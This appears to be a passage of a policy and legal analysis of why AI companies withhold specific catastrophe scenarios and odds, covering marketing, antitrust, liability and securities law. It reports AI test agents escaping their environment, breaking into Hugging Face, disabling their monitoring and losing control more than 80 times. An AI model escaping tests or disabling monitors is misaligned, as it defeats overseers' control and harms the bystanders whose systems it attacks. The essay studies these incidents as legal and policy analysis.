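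The argument is also a weaker explanation for why leaders don't give odds than for why they don't describe scenarios. Leaders who have said that AI could end humanity have presumably already faced most of the consequences of frightening people. Adding "about 5 per cent" might even reassure some of those people.

### Danger as advertising

Many critics think warnings don't hurt AI companies, because they are a form of advertising. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Often the same ability makes a model both dangerous and valuable to customers. For example, a model that can break into a well-defended server can also do work that a bank will pay for, such as finding holes in the bank's security.

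*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) makes the bluntest charge that warnings about catastrophic risk are marketing, saying that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk.'" In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Amodei's latest proposals to draw accusations that he was using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Altman hinted at something similar in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published on 3 September, when he called "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control "really bad". Nine days later he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Some critics, as in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, also suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would crush its competitors, but warnings could work as advertising even if no rules followed.

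In August, Amodei rejected the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, and that people should make that criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing" (Fortune, 2026). A company's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than his denial, because a company that only wanted publicity would warn loudly and never delay a product.

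Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Amodei wrote that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and in November he disclosed the delayed training run. The amount of revenue and the length of the delay matter, since a company might accept a short delay for the publicity. The outside evaluators are harder to explain as publicity, because their job includes reporting incidents, and a company that cared only about its image would not invite people in to find them.

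The timing looks worse for Anthropic, which issued its loudest warnings while preparing to sell shares and, according to Karpf, while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, and objected mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. The timing is weak evidence of insincerity, because the Hugging Face break-in and a burst of progress came in the same months and would have alarmed an honest executive too.

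Altman's 2015 quip about the end of the world and great companies fits the marketing thesis. But OpenAI evidently didn't need fear to attract customers, since ChatGPT was hugely popular in 2025, when Altman sounded calmer. Alphabet and Meta fit the thesis worst, despite their enormous budgets for selling AI. If talk of doom brought in business, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg would probably do more of it. Perhaps such talk appeals to recruits and technology investors but repels advertisers and parents. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* suggests that it also repels the general public, describing company founders who seem baffled when people take their warnings literally.

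A company can use warnings about AI as advertising while staying strategically silent about the details. General talk of extinction can make the company seem powerful. A specific scenario with odds and a date would tell customers exactly what might go wrong and give critics something to check, so a marketing department would leave it out. Amodei's botnet warning doesn't fit this pattern, because he gave a cause and a date. Altman's remarks about loss of control fit it better, though someone sincere but unsure of the details might say the same things.

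### Avoiding the charge of hypocrisy

A company might also withhold its odds of catastrophe because it does not want to explain why it keeps building. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis, management researchers at Brigham Young University, found a similar motive in their 2018 study *Strategic Silence*. They studied companies that hid their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises companies for their environmental record, even though membership takes money and effort.

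Carlos and Lewis searched sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 to see whether companies had publicised their membership of the index. In a post for the LSE Business Review, they reported that 15 per cent did so in 1999 and 78 per cent in 2014, and attributed the rise to the index becoming better known. Companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or similar trouble were less likely to mention their membership. Advanced Micro Devices, a chip maker, belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and publicised this every year except during a two-year period when it was fighting a lawsuit over its plan to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

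The researchers concluded that these companies expected to lose more from accusations of hypocrisy than to gain from praise. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the motive from the pattern. A company facing an environmental lawsuit may also avoid the subject because its lawyers tell it to.

An AI developer that withholds a 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk is hiding bad news rather than an achievement, but it may have the same fear. A company can say that AI carries serious risks and keep building it without sounding strange. If it says there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone, the conflict between its words and its conduct becomes much easier to see, and people will ask why it doesn't stop. With eight billion people alive, that chance means an expected loss of 800 million lives.

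A developer accused of hypocrisy for building a technology it calls dangerous may have a good answer. Suppose it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it keeps building and 12 per cent if it quits and leaves the field to more careless competitors. On those estimates, its work makes the world safer. If the risk would instead fall to 9 per cent without it, its work adds a percentage point and its critics are right. Settling the charge therefore requires estimates of the risk both with and without the developer. Amodei describes the idea behind Anthropic as reducing the overall risk compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Readers could judge that claim better if he gave both probabilities.

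Amodei gave his range and kept building, so fear of looking hypocritical has not silenced him. That fear could explain why Altman gives no odds, but nobody has produced a document or testimony showing that it does. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both warned more loudly in September, after the summer's break-ins by their models. The comparison with Carlos and Lewis is loose here, because a warning after an accident sounds honest, while a boast sounds false. A closer parallel would be a developer that stopped advertising its safety record after a break-in.

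Carlos and Lewis warned activists that close scrutiny of companies could discourage the practices activists wanted to encourage. Similarly, if every AI executive who gives a probability of catastrophe is accused of hypocrisy, and those who give none are left alone, fewer will give one. Such effects may not last, however. Allen's *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing* reports on a later study by the same researchers about companies that avoid appearing virtuous. In the article, Carlos suggested that ratings which fail to encourage good behaviour at first might still do so after a couple of decades.

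### Antitrust law and a joint pause

If slowing down alone would put a developer at too great a disadvantage, developers could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead explained that a joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, since direct competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

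Safety may not be an acceptable defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought judges might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

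The legal risk of a pause depends on how it works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies other developers, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Felstead noted that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists.

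Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 14 September, however, Altman said that his company would not hold off until it had a new law or an exemption from the antitrust rules. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

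Three days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied only on public statements and press reports. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They cited Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. The plaintiffs did not claim that the safety concerns were fake and, as Huamani noted, did not object to each company slowing down on its own. A court may decide that a few approving social media posts do not amount to an agreement. But other executives will have noticed that a public reply to a rival's proposal can be cited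 in a complaint.

Whether Lehane was right about the waiver depends on what the three companies were discussing. They can probably exchange test methods and incident reports. An agreement about the pace of development would be a much greater antitrust risk than an exchange of test results. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about waivers suggests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the same three companies were already sharing information about attempts to copy their models. But the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies that month about information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

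An exemption for such an agreement looks unlikely soon. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July, but it would protect only the sharing of information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation fits within existing law (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

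Antitrust law applies to agreements, so it gives a company no reason to withhold its own view of how or when a catastrophe might happen, or how likely it is. But it does give the company a reason to be vague about what it plans to do, because the most useful promise a developer can make is often conditional on what others do. In June, for example, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. After the lawsuit, a cautious lawyer might advise against repeating that statement, because a plaintiff could present it as an offer to competitors. Each company can still announce which test results would make it stop regardless of what its competitors do. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require every frontier developer to stop at defined danger thresholds, because the companies would then be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

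## Legal liability for knowing about a danger

Liability law, like antitrust law, may give developers a reason to be vague, in this case about the danger rather than their plans. If a company publicly describes a specific way its AI could cause harm, and that harm then occurs, the victims can quote the description in court to help prove that the company could foresee it. A jury may also punish the company for going ahead anyway. According to this argument, the company's lawyers therefore advise it to say nothing specific.

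US law largely supports the argument's steps about evidence, foresight and punishment, but silence also carries legal risks. Whether lawyers actually advise silence is a separate question.

### A company's own words as evidence

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, but a company's own statements can be used against it. In federal court, these include what an employee said about her work while she held the job, even if the company didn't authorise it. California's courts are stricter and generally require that the employee had authority to speak for the company. A chief executive's statements can be used in both. In September 2026, Samuel Marks and Anna Wang of Anthropic stressed that they were writing in a personal capacity, which may have helped the company in a Californian court but would do much less in a federal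 one.

Plaintiffs already cite executives' warnings against their companies. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Their case relied partly on what the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) called the companies' "own alarming acknowledgments". Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes Sam Altman's 2015 view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to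 cover a catastrophe. An earlier plaintiff in Hawaii, who described the case in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, cited Altman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement.

Meta has said much less about catastrophe than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the groups sued it too, which suggests that saying little offers limited protection. They quoted a mild passage in which Mark Zuckerberg listed biological risk and human control of superintelligence among "many important concerns". OpenAI would also gain little in this case by going quiet now, since Altman can't take back what he said in 2015.

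General statements like these are weak evidence about a particular accident. Judges can exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A remark about the end of the world might frighten jurors without helping them decide whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to break into Hugging Face. A report describing how agents might steal passwords to get out of a test would be much more relevant to that question. Liability could therefore help explain why executives warn about extinction in general but seldom describe specific risk scenarios.

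### Foreseeable harm

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand turned this idea into a formula, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test systems properly for $10 million, and an escape would cause $5 billion of damage. If the chance of an escape is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million and the developer should pay for the isolation. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer can reasonably decline to pay. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but plaintiffs still have to show that the danger was serious, often through expensive expert witnesses. A developer that published an estimate of 1 per cent has given plaintiffs much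 of the evidence they need, while one that published an honest estimate of 0.1 per cent has some evidence in its own defence.

In December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published something close to a specific forecast when it wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach a "high" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their scores on a hacking exercise from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. A plaintiff could use this to show that OpenAI expected its models to become capable of serious attacks. OpenAI could answer that it was concerned about people using its models to attack others, and that nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind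 of harm, so the outcome might depend on how broadly the judge defined that kind of harm.

When a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be harder to make if OpenAI had published an estimate of how many violent people would seek ChatGPT's help.

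But a company can't make a harm unforeseeable by staying silent, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A developer that claimed it had never imagined a rogue agent would have to explain why it had ignored Amodei's essays and the news from Hugging Face. Silence therefore becomes a little less useful to other developers each time one publishes its fears.

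### When a warning protects the company

Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for failure to warn if its product causes harm through a danger it should have told users about. In California, the maker is strictly liable, however careful it was, but only for dangers that it knew of or that the best available science could have revealed when it sold the product. A clear warning can be a defence. If a developer tells hospitals not to give its agent an administrator's password, and one hospital shares the password anyway, that hospital will struggle to argue that it wasn't warned.

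The defence works only against people who could have acted on the warning. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test and had no chance to refuse. A court may also find a product defective despite a warning if the maker could reasonably have designed it more safely. General warnings about extinction are an even weaker defence, since a hospital can't use them to decide which passwords to withhold.

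### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. They require more than carelessness. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A chief executive's published description of a danger helps the plaintiff by proving that someone senior knew.

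But a company that names a danger and works hard to prevent it hasn't disregarded it. Concealment can also lead to punitive damages, because California's definition of fraud includes hiding an important fact to injure people or deprive them of their rights.

Ford had not warned the public about the Pinto's fuel tank, but its private knowledge of the danger led to the best-known punitive award for a dangerous product. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that its managers had known the tank was vulnerable in rear collisions and had put off a cheap repair. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

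Several plaintiffs now accuse OpenAI of similar conduct. In April 2026 a woman whose stalker had used ChatGPT sued the company for negligence, design defect and failure to warn. She also asked for punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally for "reckless and willful conduct". The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* notes that two of the ten counts depend on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

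### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they claimed design defect and failure to warn, each as strict liability and as negligence. They alleged that in the year before Adam's death, OpenAI had relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to talk of suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

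OpenAI had published some of the rules the Raines cited, so its openness gave them evidence. But they used the rules to argue that OpenAI had dropped a safer policy, and a company that kept its policy would not face that argument. The case also offers little guidance on forecasts of catastrophe, because its strongest evidence is the record of one boy's conversations.

Seven other suits, filed by families and users in November 2025, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, alleged in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that his mental health crisis was the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to cut back safety testing. If a court accepts his argument,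 a company could be liable for choosing not to find out whether its product was dangerous. Plaintiffs often make such allegations before they have seen any internal documents.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, in a 31-page filing (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes the suit as accusing the company of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Bonta did not sue for negligence or product liability. He asked the court to order changes, make OpenAI repay money and surrender profits, and impose civil penalties.

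Foreseeability is central to the suit. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He alleged that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which Bonta treated as further evidence of poor monitoring.

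Bonta wrote that OpenAI had been publicly warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps show that it knew of the danger. He called its repeated assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments misleading. He also used OpenAI's admission to his office, made after the attack, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also cited the company's report of agents disabling their monitoring. He quoted current and former employees who feared "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

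Bonta's deception claim is based on OpenAI's assurances, while its warnings only help him prove what the company knew. The assurances could also be the most expensive part of the case. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California courts have counted in roughly this way before. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh. A lawyer worried about such penalties has more reason to cut a client's reassurances than its warnings.

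Specific promises can also be used against the developer that makes them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, used the wording of OpenAI's safety framework to accuse the company of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI rejected that reading but told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". Its lawyers may have concluded that they should write more clearly or promise less.

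OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that Bonta seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major laboratories had found. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories may persuade the public, but it is risky in court, because a danger that every major laboratory has found is one OpenAI could foresee. Common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few other tugs had them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

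Bonta also criticized OpenAI for its silence, writing that it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If OpenAI withheld the rest because it feared liability, doing so gave Bonta another complaint against it.

Other states have sued OpenAI on different grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state suits that were filed on 14 October and share long identical passages. According to Vinyas, most of the other states treat the rogue agents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT users, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims.

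### Discovery and legal privilege

A company that never mentions a danger in public may still have to show a court what it knew. In discovery, each side of a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, including emails and chat messages. State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. California Attorney General Bonta announced such a demand to OpenAI seven weeks before he sued (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

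Public statements still help plaintiffs, who must usually set out a plausible case before discovery begins. An executive's warning can supply facts they could not otherwise have obtained. A private victim without such a statement, a leaked document or a sympathetic attorney general may never see the developer's internal messages.

Legal privilege can keep a company's internal risk estimates from plaintiffs. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. If the safety team sends its estimate to the company's lawyers and asks what the law requires, that message is probably privileged, but the underlying facts are not. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that an employee can't refuse to disclose a fact merely because she also told it to a lawyer.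 A plaintiff can therefore ask an engineer under oath whether her tests showed that the model could escape.

Copying a lawyer on a business document doesn't make it privileged. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers oversaw an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. AI developers test their models to decide whether to release them, so they would probably find it hard to keep those tests secret by claiming privilege.

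Legal privilege lets a company know about a danger while withholding part of that knowledge from the public and the court, as tobacco companies' lawyers tried to do by controlling research. But a company that wants to prove to a jury that it assessed the danger carefully usually has to waive privilege over the assessment, so privileged assessments are most useful to a company that doesn't want to rely on them later.

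### One attack and three developers

Suppose an AI agent finds a password in a public code archive, uses it to enter a water company's control system, and shuts down the pumps in three cities. Nobody told it to. The damage comes to $200 million. Consider how the water company's lawsuit might go against three developers, none of which had stopped its agents from using passwords they find:

- Alder had described this kind of attack in a public report a year earlier.
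- Birch's engineers had described it only in internal messages.
- Cedar had never studied what its agents do with passwords.

The water company's lawyers can read Alder's report to the jury. It proves that Alder foresaw the attack, and since Alder did nothing to prevent it, the report is also good evidence of conscious disregard. But the report gave the water company a chance to change its password, so a jury might assign the company some of the blame. If Alder had fixed the fault, the report would be evidence that Alder took care, and the attack might never have happened.

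Birch knew as much as Alder and warned nobody. If its messages come out in discovery, the jury will learn that it knew about the danger and kept silent. Cedar can truthfully say that it did not know. The plaintiffs can answer with Alder's report, which shows that the danger was knowable, and argue that a reasonable developer would have tested for it. They might well win compensation, but they would struggle to prove that Cedar consciously disregarded a danger it had never considered.

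Suppose the likely bills, including any punitive damages, are as follows:

| Developer | What it did | Likely bill |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Warned publicly but did nothing | $500 million |
| Birch | Knew privately, and the messages come out | $600 million |
| Birch | Knew privately, and the messages stay hidden | $200 million |
| Cedar | Never studied the danger | $200 million |

On these figures, Cedar does best, without having to hide anything. Birch's silence saves it money compared with Alder only if the chance that its messages come out is below 75 per cent. At exactly 75 per cent, both expect to pay $500 million. In a lawsuit this large, a developer should not count on the chance being much lower than that, and it would also have to keep every disappointed employee from talking.

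The law may therefore do more to discourage companies from looking for dangers than from speaking about them. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about, but punitive damages mostly depend on what it did know. Law professor Wendy Wagner identified a related problem in her 1997 article on toxic chemicals, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. Victims have to prove that a chemical made them ill, and they have little evidence if the manufacturer never tested it.

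AI developers have generally not done what Cedar did. They need to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and some states now require them to assess catastrophic risks. However, OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face called, and it did not notice the Australian Medicare breach until it reviewed old records two months later. A preference for not looking would explain these failures, but carelessness or overwork would explain them equally well.

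### Damage too large to pay for

Liability can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It also does little to deter lesser catastrophes. If an AI system killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion in June 2026, and its shareholders can generally lose no more than they invested, so at least $9 trillion would go unpaid. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company that can't pay for all the damage from a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, and little to fear in court from having predicted it.

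Fear of liability fits much of what developers say, but not all of it. It would lead them to talk freely about extinction and avoid describing accidents that they could afford to pay for, which is consistent with Altman's general warnings and the scarcity of specific scenarios. But in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned in a letter that AI might within months help attackers strike hospitals and water treatment plants. More than 100 companies signed it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. The letter was about "bad actors", so OpenAI wasn't predicting that its own agents would attack a hospital. In September, however, Amodei gave a cause and a date for his botnet scenario, even though Anthropic was valuable enough to pay for at least part of the damage.

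In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extending liability to larger disasters by having courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, even without malice. If a company could expect 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe that left $9 trillion in damages unpaid, a court could add $9 billion to the damages for each accident. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent the accidents. But a developer's own published risk estimates could determine how much it owed, so developers would stop publishing them unless courts got the figures from another source.

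### What lawyers advise

The evidence that lawyers tell AI developers to keep quiet is thin and mostly indirect. The lawsuits show why a lawyer might worry, but they don't show that any lawyer advised silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who complained about the review of safety research at OpenAI, blamed its communications and lobbying staff. A draft in which a lawyer had deleted a probability because plaintiffs might use it would be far better evidence, but legal privilege would probably protect the lawyer's comments.

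Law firms' published advice is a partial substitute. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses one of the November 2025 suits against OpenAI to advise developers to watch how courts treat new theories of product liability. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns about inaccuracy. New York's law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and to give regulators confidential summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, which must not be materially false or misleading. A developer that sounds calm in public and alarmed in private would therefore create evidence against itself. Cooley's warning gives developers a reason to make the two accounts match, either by being franker in public or by writing less in private.

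In the late 1990s, companies hesitated to discuss whether their computers would fail on 1 January 2000, partly because customers might sue over what they said. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998, which generally barred plaintiffs from using these statements against a company to prove that what it said was true. A similar law for AI could protect the scenarios and probabilities that developers publish, while letting plaintiffs use internal documents and misleading reassurances. If developers still published no probabilities, fear of liability would be a poor explanation for their silence.

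## Investors and securities law

Victims of an AI accident can sue the developer for the damage, and shareholders can sue over what the developer told them, or failed to tell them, about the risk. Securities law punishes some kinds of silence and permits others. It also gives executives a reason to say less than usual for several months around a share offering.

### Silence and "no comment"

The main US ban on deceiving investors is Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5. It prohibits a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The rule covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones, so it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic long before either planned a listing.

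The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering for about two years and publicly denied the talks three times. After its directors endorsed an offer, investors who had sold their shares for less sued. The Court explained that silence is misleading only if a company has a legal duty to disclose the fact. It generally treated "no comment" as silence, so Basic could have declined to comment instead of denying the talks.

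The justices also noted that if a company truthfully denies merger rumours whenever they are false, and says "no comment" whenever they are true, investors soon learn that "no comment" confirms the rumour. The company has to give the same answer every time to keep its silence uninformative. An AI executive who readily says that the current model is safe, but refuses to discuss the next one, has the same problem.

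A duty to disclose usually covers only material facts, those a reasonable investor would consider important. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* explains that the Court judged whether an event that may never happen is material by multiplying its probability by its magnitude. If a merger would raise the price of a share from $30 to $46, a 25 per cent chance of the merger is worth $4 a share, which most investors would want to know about.

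The same calculation applies to a disaster that would ruin one company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its agents will cause an accident and the resulting lawsuits will bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $20 billion. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value, and few investors would care. The Court set no threshold, so lawyers can disagree about the cases in between.

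Human extinction fits the materiality test badly. The State of AI, a newsletter site, pointed out in September 2026 that the rules on risk disclosure assume the worst outcome is financial. It said competent lawyers could call a warning of extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or "a category error".

### Half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when investors can sue over a company's silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil for customers. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for this oil from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules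 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat as a known trend.

The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 just because a company broke such a rule. The omission must also have made a statement misleading. Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quote the Court's definition of a half-truth as a representation that states "the truth only so far as it goes". Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child telling them he had dessert.

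Macquarie's silence may still have been unlawful. Powell (2024) noted in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that the SEC can still punish companies that omit what its rules require. But private investors can no longer sue under this part of the rule when a company says nothing.

If a developer tells investors that 200 of its employees work on keeping its models under human control, but those employees have reported that none of their methods will work on the next model, investors can call the statement a half-truth. If the developer had never mentioned the team, they would have no statement to challenge. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the developer either to tell investors the whole story or to drop the subject, which is usually easier.

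An AI developer's lawyer could advise it to keep its statements about risk vague. Courts rarely let investors sue over a statement as general as "we take safety seriously", which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A vague acknowledgement that AI carries serious risks is also hard to prove false.

A company can mislead investors even with a risk warning, if the warning presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In March 2018, Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of people who used its social network, Google+. Investors sued its parent company, Alphabet, alleging that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and that executives then chose to keep quiet. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let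 the investors' main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. If the investors were right, a frontier developer was strategically silent about a danger to its users, though not a catastrophic one.

### The stricter rule for a first sale of shares

A company loses much of its freedom to stay silent when it first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood, omits a material fact that the rules require, or misleads them by leaving something out. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company has very few defences, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

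Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. If the price fell to $50 because investors learned of a danger that the company had left out of its S-1, buyers could claim damages of up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

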